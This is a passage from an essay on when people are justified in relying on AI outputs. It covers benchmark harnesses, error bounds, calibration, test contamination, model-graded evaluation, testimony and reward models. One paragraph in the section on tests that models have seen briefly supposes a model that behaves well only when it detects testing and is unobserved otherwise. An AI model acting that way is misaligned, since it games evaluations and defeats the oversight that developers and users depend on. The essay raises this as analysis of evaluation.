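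The difference comes from the "harness", the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses worked for the previous version of the model. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

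| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the standard harness and almost none in the adapted one. Even in the standard harness, the model did worse on "low" than on "none". So adding up the separate effects of each setting wouldn't give the score for a combination of them. Lyons's theory allows for this because it classifies a process by all its parameter values together. On that theory, the table describes 12 processes that share one set of weights, and each score is the record of one process.

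People who ignore this can credit a record to the wrong process. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the adapted harness and Sol's from the standard one. TNW had itself published the comparison without mentioning this difference. Yet more than a month before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that Sol did far better when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

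The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures a model together with the setup around it. ARC Prize defends its standard setup as the way to compare companies fairly. Both seem right, because they answer different questions. A hospital choosing between models might want scores from a common setup. Once it has installed a model, it needs that model's record in the hospital's own setup, which is probably neither of ARC Prize's setups.

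Tools and prompts are harder to classify. Letting a model search a drug reference adds a step, so it changes the algorithm. A prompt is part of the input, and replacing one drug's name with another's would usually change only the subject matter. But an instruction such as "search before you answer" could affect the answer to every question, as a parameter does. Someone would have to test whether the instruction has a regular effect.

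Lyons's answer therefore works for language models up to a point. It gives a good reason to record the version, tools and settings behind every score, and to distrust the score when any of them changes. We can't yet use it to identify the processes inside the model. Lyons also deliberately sets aside the question of which environment matters, and for users of a model the environment includes the questions people ask it.

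### What a perfect record proves

Even when the type of process is settled, past results are only a sample of what that process would do. Lyons makes a similar point about a coin that someone flips once and then destroys. It landed the same way on 100% of its flips, but that doesn't mean it was biased.

Suppose a model gives n answers and all are right. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a perfect run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

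(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 answers without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A hospital network that displayed 50,000 warnings a year at that error rate would display about 150 false ones. To show this way that errors are rarer than one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 correct answers in a row.

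The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated trials of a language model often are not. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every prompt six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. For the same five models, the estimate averaged 86%.

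That drop is large, but smaller than independent errors would cause. A model that failed 3% of the time at random would get 16 answers right in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because a model tends to fail the same prompts repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, succeeded on 97.8% of single tries, and its chance of at least one success in four tries was only 97.9%. Its six answers to one prompt therefore provide little more evidence about other prompts than one answer would. Kelly and colleagues allow for this by treating the family as the unit when they calculate margins of error. The best models solved all 136 families at least once, a result for which the researchers give a 95% interval of 97.3% to 100%. The 3/n rule gives nearly the same limit, a failure rate of at most about 2.2%.

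Their results also show that a record can carry over badly to a question that looks almost identical. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but made only 11 errors on the other three prompts combined. Someone who had tested just those three would have expected the fourth to go well. People can't rely on their own sense of what is easy, either. Across 19 categories of question, those people found easier tended to be harder for the models (a correlation of −0.64).

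Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so the 86% does not measure how consistent these models are in everyday use.

### Common and rare questions

Suppose pharmacists test a model on 1,000 questions about drug interactions, and it gets 950 right. Of these questions, 900 concern common pairs of drugs and 100 concern rare pairs:

| Questions | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
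|---|---|---|---|
| 900 common | 882 | 98% | 97% to 99% |
| 100 rare | 68 | 68% | 58% to 76% |
| 1,000 in all | 950 | 95% | 93% to 96% |

A clinician who relies on the overall figure when asking about a rare pair will expect an error 5% of the time, but the evidence for such pairs suggests 32%. More testing with the same mix of questions would make the overall figure more precise, but no more relevant to her question.

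The pharmacists could divide the questions further, for instance by splitting the rare pairs into ten drug classes with ten questions each. Each group would resemble her case more closely but provide very little evidence. Even if the model got all ten questions in a class right, its error rate there could be as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 30%.) A sensible tester divides the questions when there is reason to expect a difference between groups and enough data to detect it. This takes judgement and wouldn't satisfy Conee and Feldman as a theory of justification, but it is good enough for deciding what to look up.

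Lyons's theory seems to guide the clinician poorly here. If the model handles rare and common pairs with the same algorithm, and rarity is not a parameter, then its answers about both come from one process that is right 95% of the time. Lyons could reply that rarity probably does affect the processing, since the model saw less text about rare pairs in training. He says something similar about a birdwatcher who uses seven features to identify blue jays and only two to identify crows. This reply may well be correct, but the clinician doesn't need it confirmed, because seeing the 68% already gives her a defeater for relying on the 95%.

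The model's overall accuracy also depends on what fraction of the questions are about rare pairs. If that fraction is r, accuracy is 0.98 − 0.30r. In the test r was 10%. In a specialist clinic where r is 50%, the same model's accuracy would be 83%. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use. It could easily happen in an ordinary hospital too, if clinicians rely on memory for common pairs and use the model only when they are stuck.

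A change in the mix is fairly easy to correct for if someone has measured accuracy separately for each group. Correcting is harder when the accuracy within a group changes, perhaps because a new drug came out after the model was trained or the medical evidence changed. The hospital can't detect this from the old record, so it would have to keep checking samples of new answers.

It would help if the model flagged its doubtful answers. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it attaches to its claims match how often they are true, so that, for example, 80% of the claims it rates 80% likely are true. The model in the example would be perfectly calibrated over the whole test if it gave every answer a probability of 95%, but that wouldn't help the clinician tell good answers from bad. If it gave 98% for the common pairs and 68% for the rare ones, it would also be calibrated, and the clinician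 would know when to consult a pharmacist. These separate probabilities would stay calibrated in the specialist clinic as long as only the mix of questions changed, whereas a uniform 95% would be too high because only 83% of the answers there would be right.

To measure calibration, testers have to look at correct answers as well as mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Anthropic's models may be better at signalling errors, or they may just hedge more in general. The researchers can't tell which, because they did not label hedging in correct answers.

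### Tests that models have seen

A benchmark can also measure a different ability from the one its users care about. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model receives a description and the code from before the fix, and must write a repair that passes hidden tests. AI companies widely used it to report progress. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

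One reason was that some of the problems had appeared in the models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question a model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem in the benchmark. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. A score that includes such cases partly measures recall of old repairs, but a company with a new bug needs to know how often the model succeeds without that help.

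Faulty tests, by contrast, lowered scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs because the model had not used a function name that the description never mentioned. The benchmark could therefore both overstate and understate a model's ability, and nobody could recover the true rate from the score alone. Scores also depended on the harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", notes that models did significantly better after Epoch upgraded its test software and raised its limits on text length.

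Testers can reduce the first problem by keeping questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on tasks that the organisers hold back. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept the other 432 private.

Secrecy does not help if a model behaves differently when someone is testing it. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras has a perfect record on camera, and more photographs would not show how he drives elsewhere. Similarly, test results for such a model show only how it behaves under test, and the 3/n bound does not extend to ordinary use. Checking random answers from real use avoids this problem, provided the model can't tell which answers someone will check.

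### Sources that vouch for themselves

All of these records depend on someone finding out which answers were true. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable, though in fact it is. She sees that it reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is highly reliable. This reasoning is called bootstrapping. She has learned nothing about the gauge, because one stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record.

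Vogel meant this as an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, and there seems to be nothing wrong with combining two justified beliefs or generalising from many cases. So a simple reliabilist theory appears to justify her conclusion. A reliabilist could answer that her method is bad because it would rate any gauge as perfectly accurate, even a broken one. But that answer describes her method as "using a gauge to check itself". If it is described as "using this good gauge to check itself", it always leads to the truth, and the generality problem returns. Evidentialists can answer more easily, by saying that Roxanne had no reason to believe the first reading.

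AI developers risk the same mistake when they use one model to grade another. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, and the grader marks 40 of them correct because it would make the same errors. Even if it catches the other ten and makes no other mistakes, the measured accuracy will be 99% instead of 95%. Checking a model by asking it again is usually worse. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on *Humanity's First Exam* recurred on every attempt, so repeating an answer would have been weak evidence that the answer was right.

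A grader with an independent source of truth is in a better position than Roxanne. Kelly and colleagues used a Google model to grade the answers, but gave it a reference answer or marking guide for every prompt. An Anthropic model then reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged that only 3% of them might have been acceptable. This suggests that few answers were wrongly failed, but the review didn't cover the answers that passed, so it doesn't show how many of those were wrong.

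Developers can also test the grader itself, including a specialist grader such as a model trained to verify proofs. In the drug example, pharmacists could check a random 300 of the answers the grader passed against a reference. If all 300 were correct, probably at most about 1% of the passed answers would be wrong.

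## Can someone rely on a system whose workings are hidden?

A pharmacist who checks 300 of a grader's answers learns how often the grader is right, but not how it works. Some people think knowing how often it is right isn't enough when a patient's health is at stake. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has suggested excluding such "black boxes" from sensitive fields like medicine. Durán and Jongsma disagree, and Durán has developed a version of reliabilism to explain why.

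### Opacity and transparency

Philosophers call a system whose workings are hidden "epistemically opaque". By Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a person at a particular time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" (quoted in Schmidt and Blatt, 2026, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*).

Whether a system is opaque depends on who is examining it and when. A program that looks up drug pairs in a list is opaque to the clinician but not to the programmer who wrote it last week. A large language model is opaque to everyone, including its developers. Durán and Jongsma imagine stopping a complex algorithm halfway through a run. Nobody could work out what state it was in, how it had got there or what it would do next, because people remember too little and calculate too slowly.

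The definition is so demanding that the clinician's drug reference is opaque to her too, because she doesn't know who compiled the entry or which trials they read. Yet few people would tell her to stop using it.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defines the view he opposes: a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe the algorithm took that path. One tool for showing such a path, LIME, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one. If the complex model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted in favour of the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

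Durán and Jongsma object that the explaining tool may be as opaque as the system it explains. The doctor needs a reason to think that the tool's chart is accurate, and a second tool that explained the first would raise the same question. People can test an explanation, though, which weakens the objection. If the chart gives sneezing as the main reason, they can delete "sneezing" from the record and see whether the prediction changes. But someone who trusts the tool because it has passed many such tests is relying on its track record, which Durán and Jongsma would presumably accept.

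Knowing how a system reached an output is also not enough to justify relying on it. Durán discusses a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Suppose someone shows that it labelled a man a criminal because of the curve of his mouth and the distance between his eyes. This explains the label but gives no reason to believe that he has committed a crime.

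### Computational reliabilism

Durán's alternative, computational reliabilism, replaces transparency with reliability. He counts an algorithm as reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. Durán and Jongsma illustrate this with an imaginary system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. The staff can't follow the calculation, but dose-AI's reliability justifies them in believing that a dose is right.

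An earlier manuscript by Durán, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, describes the view as "frequentist", which ties reliability to how often a system succeeds. In the 2025 chapter, he prefers to call reliability a propensity. An algorithm is reliable in this sense if it would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, so dose-AI could be reliable on its first day, before it had any record. But nobody can observe a propensity directly, so the staff need signs of it, which Durán calls reliability indicators and sorts into three types.

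One basis for relying on a system whose workings are hidden is the technical performance of its algorithms. This includes accuracy and error rates, and how developers collected their data, chose a design and dealt with errors. To validate a program that predicts the course of a disease, developers might compare its predictions with the records of similar past patients. Methods that worked well in earlier programs also count in a system's favour, and signs of past failures count against it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to keep a software fault from harming patients.

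Durán's second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns the knowledge that people put into a system. His main example is BenevolentAI, which researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Its developers, with help from physicians and chemists, had built in known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán thinks this makes its suggestions better justified than those of a program that found the same drug only by looking for patterns in data.

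The third type is the social construction of reliability, which covers debate, testing and replication by other people. After the announcement about baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, making it risky for patients with poor immunity. The original team largely accepted this limit, and later laboratory tests supported the team's original suggestion. Durán seems to mean that criticism helps to establish where a system is reliable and where it isn't, although the name might suggest that a system becomes reliable when enough people agree that it is.

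He presents all of these indicators as external to the algorithm, but they are not all facts about outcomes:

| Indicator | Example | What kind of fact it is |
|---|---|---|
| Data, design and error handling | The Therac-25's cryptic error messages | Production |
| Validation and benchmarks | Comparing predictions with past patients | Past performance |
| History of a method | A search method that worked in other programs | Past performance of other systems |
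| Expert knowledge | Physicians and chemists helping to build a system | Production |
| Built-in scientific knowledge | BenevolentAI's map of diseases, genes and drugs | Production |
| Debate and replication | The dispute over baricitinib | Mostly checks on particular outputs |

The facts about production concern how people made the system, not how it arrived at a particular answer. They support a belief through a generalisation, for example that carefully tested software gives fewer wrong doses than carelessly tested software. People know this from seeing many programs succeed and fail. Careful construction is therefore also evidence from a track record, but the record belongs to a broad class of similar systems rather than to the one in use.

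A broad record of how a system was developed is better than nothing when the system is new. A hospital that has just installed a dosing AI may have to wait years to learn how its patients fare, but it can find out today whether the developers tested the system on people with kidney disease. Once the hospital has checked thousands of doses, how the developers worked matters less, except for unusual patients whom those checks don't cover.

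Durán's definition doesn't make clear whether the indicators are part of reliability or evidence of it. It says a reliable algorithm must produce mostly true outputs, and people must have designed and maintained it using diverse indicators. Suppose a careless programmer happens to write a dosing program that is right 99.9% of the time. The program meets the first condition but not the second, yet it would be odd to call it unreliable, so the indicators are better understood as evidence. Durán also doesn't say how to weigh indicators that conflict, for instance when a carelessly built system outperforms a carefully built one.

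### High scores that justify little

Durán uses the face-reading program to argue that accuracy alone can't justify a belief. Wu and Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of them showing people convicted of crimes or wanted by police. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, and when they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, as expected if the program had been picking up a real pattern. Durán treats the 0.954 as an accuracy of about 95%, though it is strictly the chance that the program ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. He objects that the program has no connection to what psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime, so a high score gives its classifications no scientific standing.

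This argument may be right, but a reliabilist can reject the verdicts without it. Suppose the program correctly classifies 95% of each group. In the photograph collection, where about four in ten people belong to the "criminal" group, 93% of the people it labels as criminals will belong to that group. In a crowd where only one in a hundred people does, 16% will. Believing the label would then be a very unreliable way to form beliefs about strangers, even if the program still classified 95% of each group correctly.

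Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, is a more realistic case. According to Durán, it was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. The local doctors could have been wrong, so this isn't quite a measure of error. Still, a Danish hospital would have had little reason to rely on the American results. Durán concludes that some algorithms are only locally reliable.

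### Belief and action

Smart, James and colleagues accept much of this view in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020). They argue that people who use machine learning are already reliabilists in practice. They compare a trained image classifier with an expert birdwatcher who recognises a pink-spotted flycatcher but can't say exactly how. A novice who guesses the same species is also right, but only the expert is justified.

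They object that a reliable system can justify a belief without morally justifying what someone does with it. In high-stakes uses, they want a "moral wrapper" around the system, meaning robust human procedures that govern how people use its outputs. They also point out that a model can't account for extenuating circumstances its developers didn't anticipate unless someone retrains it.

Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified belief is not enough for action. They describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the predicted risk is high, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the prediction and are trying to be safe. Doctors would face this choice less often if the algorithm were more accurate,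 but they would still have to decide how to weigh an unnecessary treatment against a late one.

If belief and action separate this neatly, Smart and colleagues have described something that computational reliabilism was never meant to do, rather than a fault in it. Schmidt and Blatt doubt that the separation is so neat. In a well-known example they use, a driver remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays and so decides not to queue on Friday. If missing the deposit would cost a small fine, most people would say she knows the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, they may say she doesn't know and should check, although her memory is equally good in both cases. Philosophers call this effect of the stakes on knowledge pragmatic encroachment. If it is real, dose-AI has to be right more often than a film recommendation system for anyone to be justified in believing its outputs.

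Other philosophers reply that the driver knows as much when the stakes are high as when they are low, and that the stakes change only what she should do. This disagreement seems to make little difference in a hospital, because both sides would tell the staff to check a chemotherapy dose more carefully than a film recommendation.

### The person who reads the output

Schmidt and Blatt's more important criticism is that Durán attributes reliability to the computer, even though the process that ends in a belief also includes a person. They consider a rescue robot that police could send into a building where someone may have made a radioactive bomb. When the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may be certain that there is a door, but an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Similarly, the robot's radiation map works only for radiation from solid objects, so an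 officer who doesn't know this could think a contaminated laboratory is safe.

In another example from Durán's chapter, researchers trained a network to predict the risk of death from pneumonia, and it rated patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but the patients did not all receive the same care, so a doctor would be wrong to take "low risk" to mean "needs less treatment."

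A simple calculation shows how much the reader can matter. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, supposes that a fraction *a* of an AI's claims are true, and that a user correctly judges each claim, true or false, with probability *b*. The user believes a true claim with probability *b* and a false one with probability 1 − *b*. By Bayes' theorem, the share of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is

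ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If 60% of a model's claims are true and a user judges 90% of them correctly, about 93% of the claims the user accepts will be true. That falls to 78% for a user who judges 70% correctly, and to 60% for one who judges only half correctly. So the same model can be a good source for a pharmacist but a poor one for a patient, who is less able to recognize its errors.

The result is a little less impressive than it looks, because a user who can already judge nine claims out of ten correctly doesn't need much help, and the people who most need help are likely to be the worst judges. Even such a user would do poorly with a very unreliable source. If only one warning in nine were true, about 53% of the warnings she believed would be true. Iizuka also warns that people may have learned to spot falsehoods from human cues, such as hesitation, that models don't give in the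 same way.

Durán has since acknowledged that the relevant process includes more than the algorithm. Schmidt and Blatt report this but say he has not worked out the consequences.

### Reasons that the user can give

Schmidt and Blatt's third criticism returns to the dispute between reliabilists and evidentialists. A police officer may happen to have a reliable robot, but she can't responsibly send people into the building unless she has some reason to think it is reliable. They call such a reason an internal justification, and they think computational reliabilism already requires one, because users are supposed to look for indicators of reliability. If so, the theory is closer to evidentialism than its name suggests. The system's reliability justifies the belief in Goldman's sense, while the indicators give the user evidence of that reliability.

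Most users can't assess the indicators themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to divide the work and produce a certificate that an officer could rely on. Developers would give independent certifiers a "construction model" listing the main design choices and components, how the components interact, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. The certifiers would test the system together with the people who will use it, and might require something like a clinical trial. They would also certify the users' training.

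This brings back some need for transparency, because certifiers must know roughly how a system works to guess how it might fail. Durán and Jongsma concede something similar. They write that their theory does not require transparency, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. These statements are hard to reconcile. The theory would be consistent if it required some people to know something about the workings, but not necessarily the doctor at the bedside.

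Trusting certifiers seems open to the same objection that Durán and Jongsma raise against explaining tools, which is that they move the problem from one opaque thing to another. Schmidt and Blatt answer that certifiers work to public standards, and that in a liberal democracy other experts and journalists can expose bad certifiers. This answer is reasonable where such scrutiny exists, but an officer who sees only a logo on the side of the robot, and has no idea who issued it, has little justification for relying on the robot.

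### Witnesses and instruments

Someone who relies on a certificate is taking the certifier's word. Philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which one person tells another something, and they disagree about when the hearer is justified in believing it.

Suppose a stranger tells a visitor that the station is on the left. According to reductionists, who usually trace their view to David Hume, she is justified in believing him only if she has other reasons to think he is probably right. She may have noticed, for example, that local people usually know the way and rarely lie. Her justification reduces to what she has learned from perception, memory and reasoning. Anti-reductionists, who draw on Thomas Reid, hold that she may simply believe him unless she has a reason not to. On this view, testimony is a basic source of justification, like perception.

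Reductionists have trouble explaining children's knowledge, because children learn most of what they know from adults before they can check whether those adults are reliable. Critics of anti-reductionism usually object that it condones gullibility.

Instruments seem to work differently, in that nobody has a default right to believe their readings. Iizuka summarises a theory of Sosa's that a belief based on a thermometer is justified only if the thermometer is reliable in the situation and the user has a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so. She might have seen it give good results many times, or heard from someone else that it works.

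This is why it matters whether a model is more like a witness or an instrument. If anti-reductionism is true and models are witnesses, the clinician at an unfamiliar terminal is entitled to believe the warning about warfarin unless there is reason to doubt it. If models are instruments, she first needs a reason to think that this one works. If reductionism is true, the classification hardly matters, because she needs a reason in both cases.

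Many philosophers have assumed that a witness passes on what she herself knows, which would seem to rule out anything without beliefs as a witness. Jennifer Lackey's case of a consistent liar is a good argument against this. After a brain operation, Bertha regularly mistakes one wild animal for another and lies about what she thinks she saw. When she sees a deer, she might take it for a horse and then say, intending to deceive, that she saw a deer. The two faults cancel out, so her statements about animals are reliable even though her beliefs are not, and Lackey holds that people who believe her can gain knowledge. If Lackey is right, a hearer needs reliable statements, and the speaker's beliefs matter only if they affect those statements.

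Lackey does not extend this to language models, though it would be natural to do so. Freiman (2024) reports in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey counts a communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey information or the hearer reasonably takes it that way. A chatbot's answer could meet the second condition, but Lackey also says that testimony comes from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives.

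Freiman finds three assumptions behind the common view that machines can't testify. A witness must intend to tell someone something, must be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something we can trust, not just rely on. The last assumption comes from Annette Baier's idea that people can betray us, whereas a shelf that collapses can only disappoint us. Freiman accepts that machines meet none of these conditions. Even so, a driver who hears from her navigation system that a road is closed forms a belief from a sentence rather than by reading a dial.

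He therefore proposes intermediate categories. In earlier work he called beliefs like the driver's "technology-based", and in the 2024 paper he defines "AI-testimony", which must meet three conditions. First, the output must state or imply a proposition. Second, an AI must have generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved. Third, receiving it must feel to the user much like hearing it from a person. A recorded station announcement and a text message from the user's brother read aloud by a phone both fail the second condition, because a person chose the words.

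Freiman's categories describe the experience well, but they don't help anyone decide what to believe. His formal definition says that a user gains *knowledge* by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the proposition is true. Because the definition doesn't mention reliability, read literally it would let the clinician gain knowledge from a program that generates drug warnings at random, whenever one happened to be true. He may have meant only to classify a kind of source, which would leave open when beliefs from that source are justified. Duede similarly argues that what justifies belief in the reliability of deep learning, the technique behind language models, doesn't reduce to what justifies trusting instruments or experts.

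Iizuka suggests distinguishing witnesses from instruments by what the user does. Someone who believes a sentence exactly as it stands is treating its source as a witness, and someone who interprets it first is treating the source as an instrument. We treat people both ways too. If a friend who always exaggerates says that a thousand people came to the party, we conclude that it was crowded. The engineer who reads the robot's "door, 100%" as "probably a door" is doing the same. This explains how one model can be a witness to one user and an instrument to another, but not which of them is right.

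### Do models judge anything?

Two recent papers seem to give opposite answers on whether models deserve trust. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research say that models could deserve trust if they met three conditions. The first is demonstrable competence, which experts would test in each field before wide use. This includes keeping up with change, so a model that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the Church's views. The second is falsifiability. A model should be able to state what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would show its conclusion to be wrong. The third is epistemically virtuous behaviour, such as avoiding false statements, admitting ignorance and revising views in light of new evidence.

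Marchal and colleagues set aside whether models have real beliefs. In their "functionalist" approach, if a model reliably behaves as an honest and careful person would, it does the same job as that person, whatever happens inside it.

They also expect the basis of trust to change. If models come to know more than people in some field, nobody will be able to grade the models' answers, and evaluators will have to judge whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Testability is the most useful of the three because it leads to a check on the claim itself. A well-written falsehood can be plausible and consistent, and a true discovery may at first seem implausible. Unless people have found that reasoning with these qualities usually reaches true conclusions, they have little reason to accept the qualities as a substitute for accuracy.

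Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models form, hold or revise beliefs. They describe next-word prediction as a random walk through language and list seven differences from human judgement, including that models have no experience of the world, no goals and no way to monitor their own uncertainty. They argue that a model therefore can't deserve trust or fail to deserve it. They use "Epistemia" for what happens when fluent language replaces evaluation, and they say the problem remains even when the answers are accurate.

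The description of next-word prediction is correct, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion because it leaves out what determines the probabilities. If a model gives "dangerous" a high probability when two drugs interact and a low one when they don't, its answers are a good guide to interactions, whatever we call the process. People are justified in relying on a pocket calculator for sums, though it has no beliefs, goals or experience. Similarly, a model's "I'm not sure" is useful to the clinician if answers containing it are wrong more often than answers without it, even if, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say, these are only words and don't signal the model's internal confidence.

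If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that models have no beliefs, that is a reason not to treat models as witnesses in the ordinary sense, but not a reason to avoid using them as instruments. Marchal and colleagues could accept this too, since their three conditions concern only what models do. The two groups disagree about whether good behaviour is enough for trust, and part of that disagreement is about what "trust" means.

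The talk of Epistemia reflects a more practical worry that people will stop evaluating what they read. Hila (2024) presents a more moderate version in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, granting that models can reliably pass on information and so provide reliabilist justification. But a person who accepts an answer without understanding the reasons for it lacks "reflective" justification, and if whole professions did this, fewer people could tell when the models were wrong. The same is true to some extent of drug references. A clinician who looks up an interaction usually doesn't read the trials, but this works because some other people do.

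### Is there a default right to believe a model?

A user with no evidence about a model could be justified in believing it only if she were entitled to believe it by default. Two common reasons for believing people by default don't easily apply to models.

One difference between a person and a computer is that people take responsibility for what they say. A stranger who sends a visitor the wrong way for fun can expect blame. Sanford Goldberg has pointed out that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the user, not the computer. Freiman likewise assigns responsibility to the people and companies behind the system, and admits that it is hard to divide among so many. None of them considered whether warfarin was dangerous for this patient, so none vouched for the warning as a pharmacist would.

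The other reason is that most of what people say is true and hearers are fairly good at noticing when it isn't. Adam Carter has defended an optimistic, anti-reductionist view of ChatGPT, partly by arguing that users can filter its claims. Whether this works depends on the two numbers in Iizuka's formula, and both vary widely. The best models answer well over 90% of some kinds of question correctly, while only one in nine of ChatGPT-5's alerts in the Turkish hospital matched the reference's serious categories. A default entitlement to believe "what language models say" would cover both cases. A narrower entitlement might cover only the tasks that models do well, but then the user would need evidence about reliability to know whether her task was one of them.

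The reductionist position therefore seems better for language models, even for someone who rejects it for people. In practice, the two positions differ less for anyone who has heard that chatbots sometimes invent facts, because anti-reductionists allow defeaters (reasons to withhold trust), and this is one. They differ most for users who haven't heard this, who are also likely to be bad at filtering out false answers.

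The clinician at the unfamiliar terminal may still have a reason to believe the program's warning. If the clinic's managers have told staff to check prescriptions with the program, their instruction is ordinary human testimony that it is fit for the job. An anti-reductionist will say that she may believe her managers by default, and a reductionist will ask whether clinics usually test what they install. Either way, she treats the program as an instrument and the managers as witnesses. If she learns that they never tested it and chose it because it was cheap, she no longer has a reason to believe the warning.

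## Does rewarding correct steps produce sounder reasoning than rewarding correct answers?

That clinic's managers might say in their defence that pharmacists graded every step of the program's reasoning during training. Whether this is a good reason to trust its warnings depends partly on how grading steps affects a model. Researchers have studied this mostly in mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer and a solution divides fairly naturally into steps.

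### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, give the usual definitions. An outcome reward model takes a question q and a whole solution x, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right:

p = ORM(q, x)

A process reward model makes a separate estimate for each step. Given the question and the steps so far, it estimates the probability that step xₜ is correct:

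pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

To rank whole solutions, developers must combine the step scores into one number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied them. The product is the probability that every step is correct, provided that each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. A solution with twenty steps that each score 0.98 gets 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The same arithmetic made long chains of reasoning a problem for Goldman. Long solutions also score lower than short ones whose steps score the same, since ten steps at 0.98 get about 0.82. Taking the lowest step score instead would give both solutions 0.98. Lightman and colleagues tried both methods and did slightly better with the product.

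Picking the highest-scoring of several finished solutions can improve the answers users see, but only training on the scores changes how the model reasons.

### Right answers with faulty steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of rewarding correct steps with rewarding correct answers. The DeepMind team used a model with 70 billion weights and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

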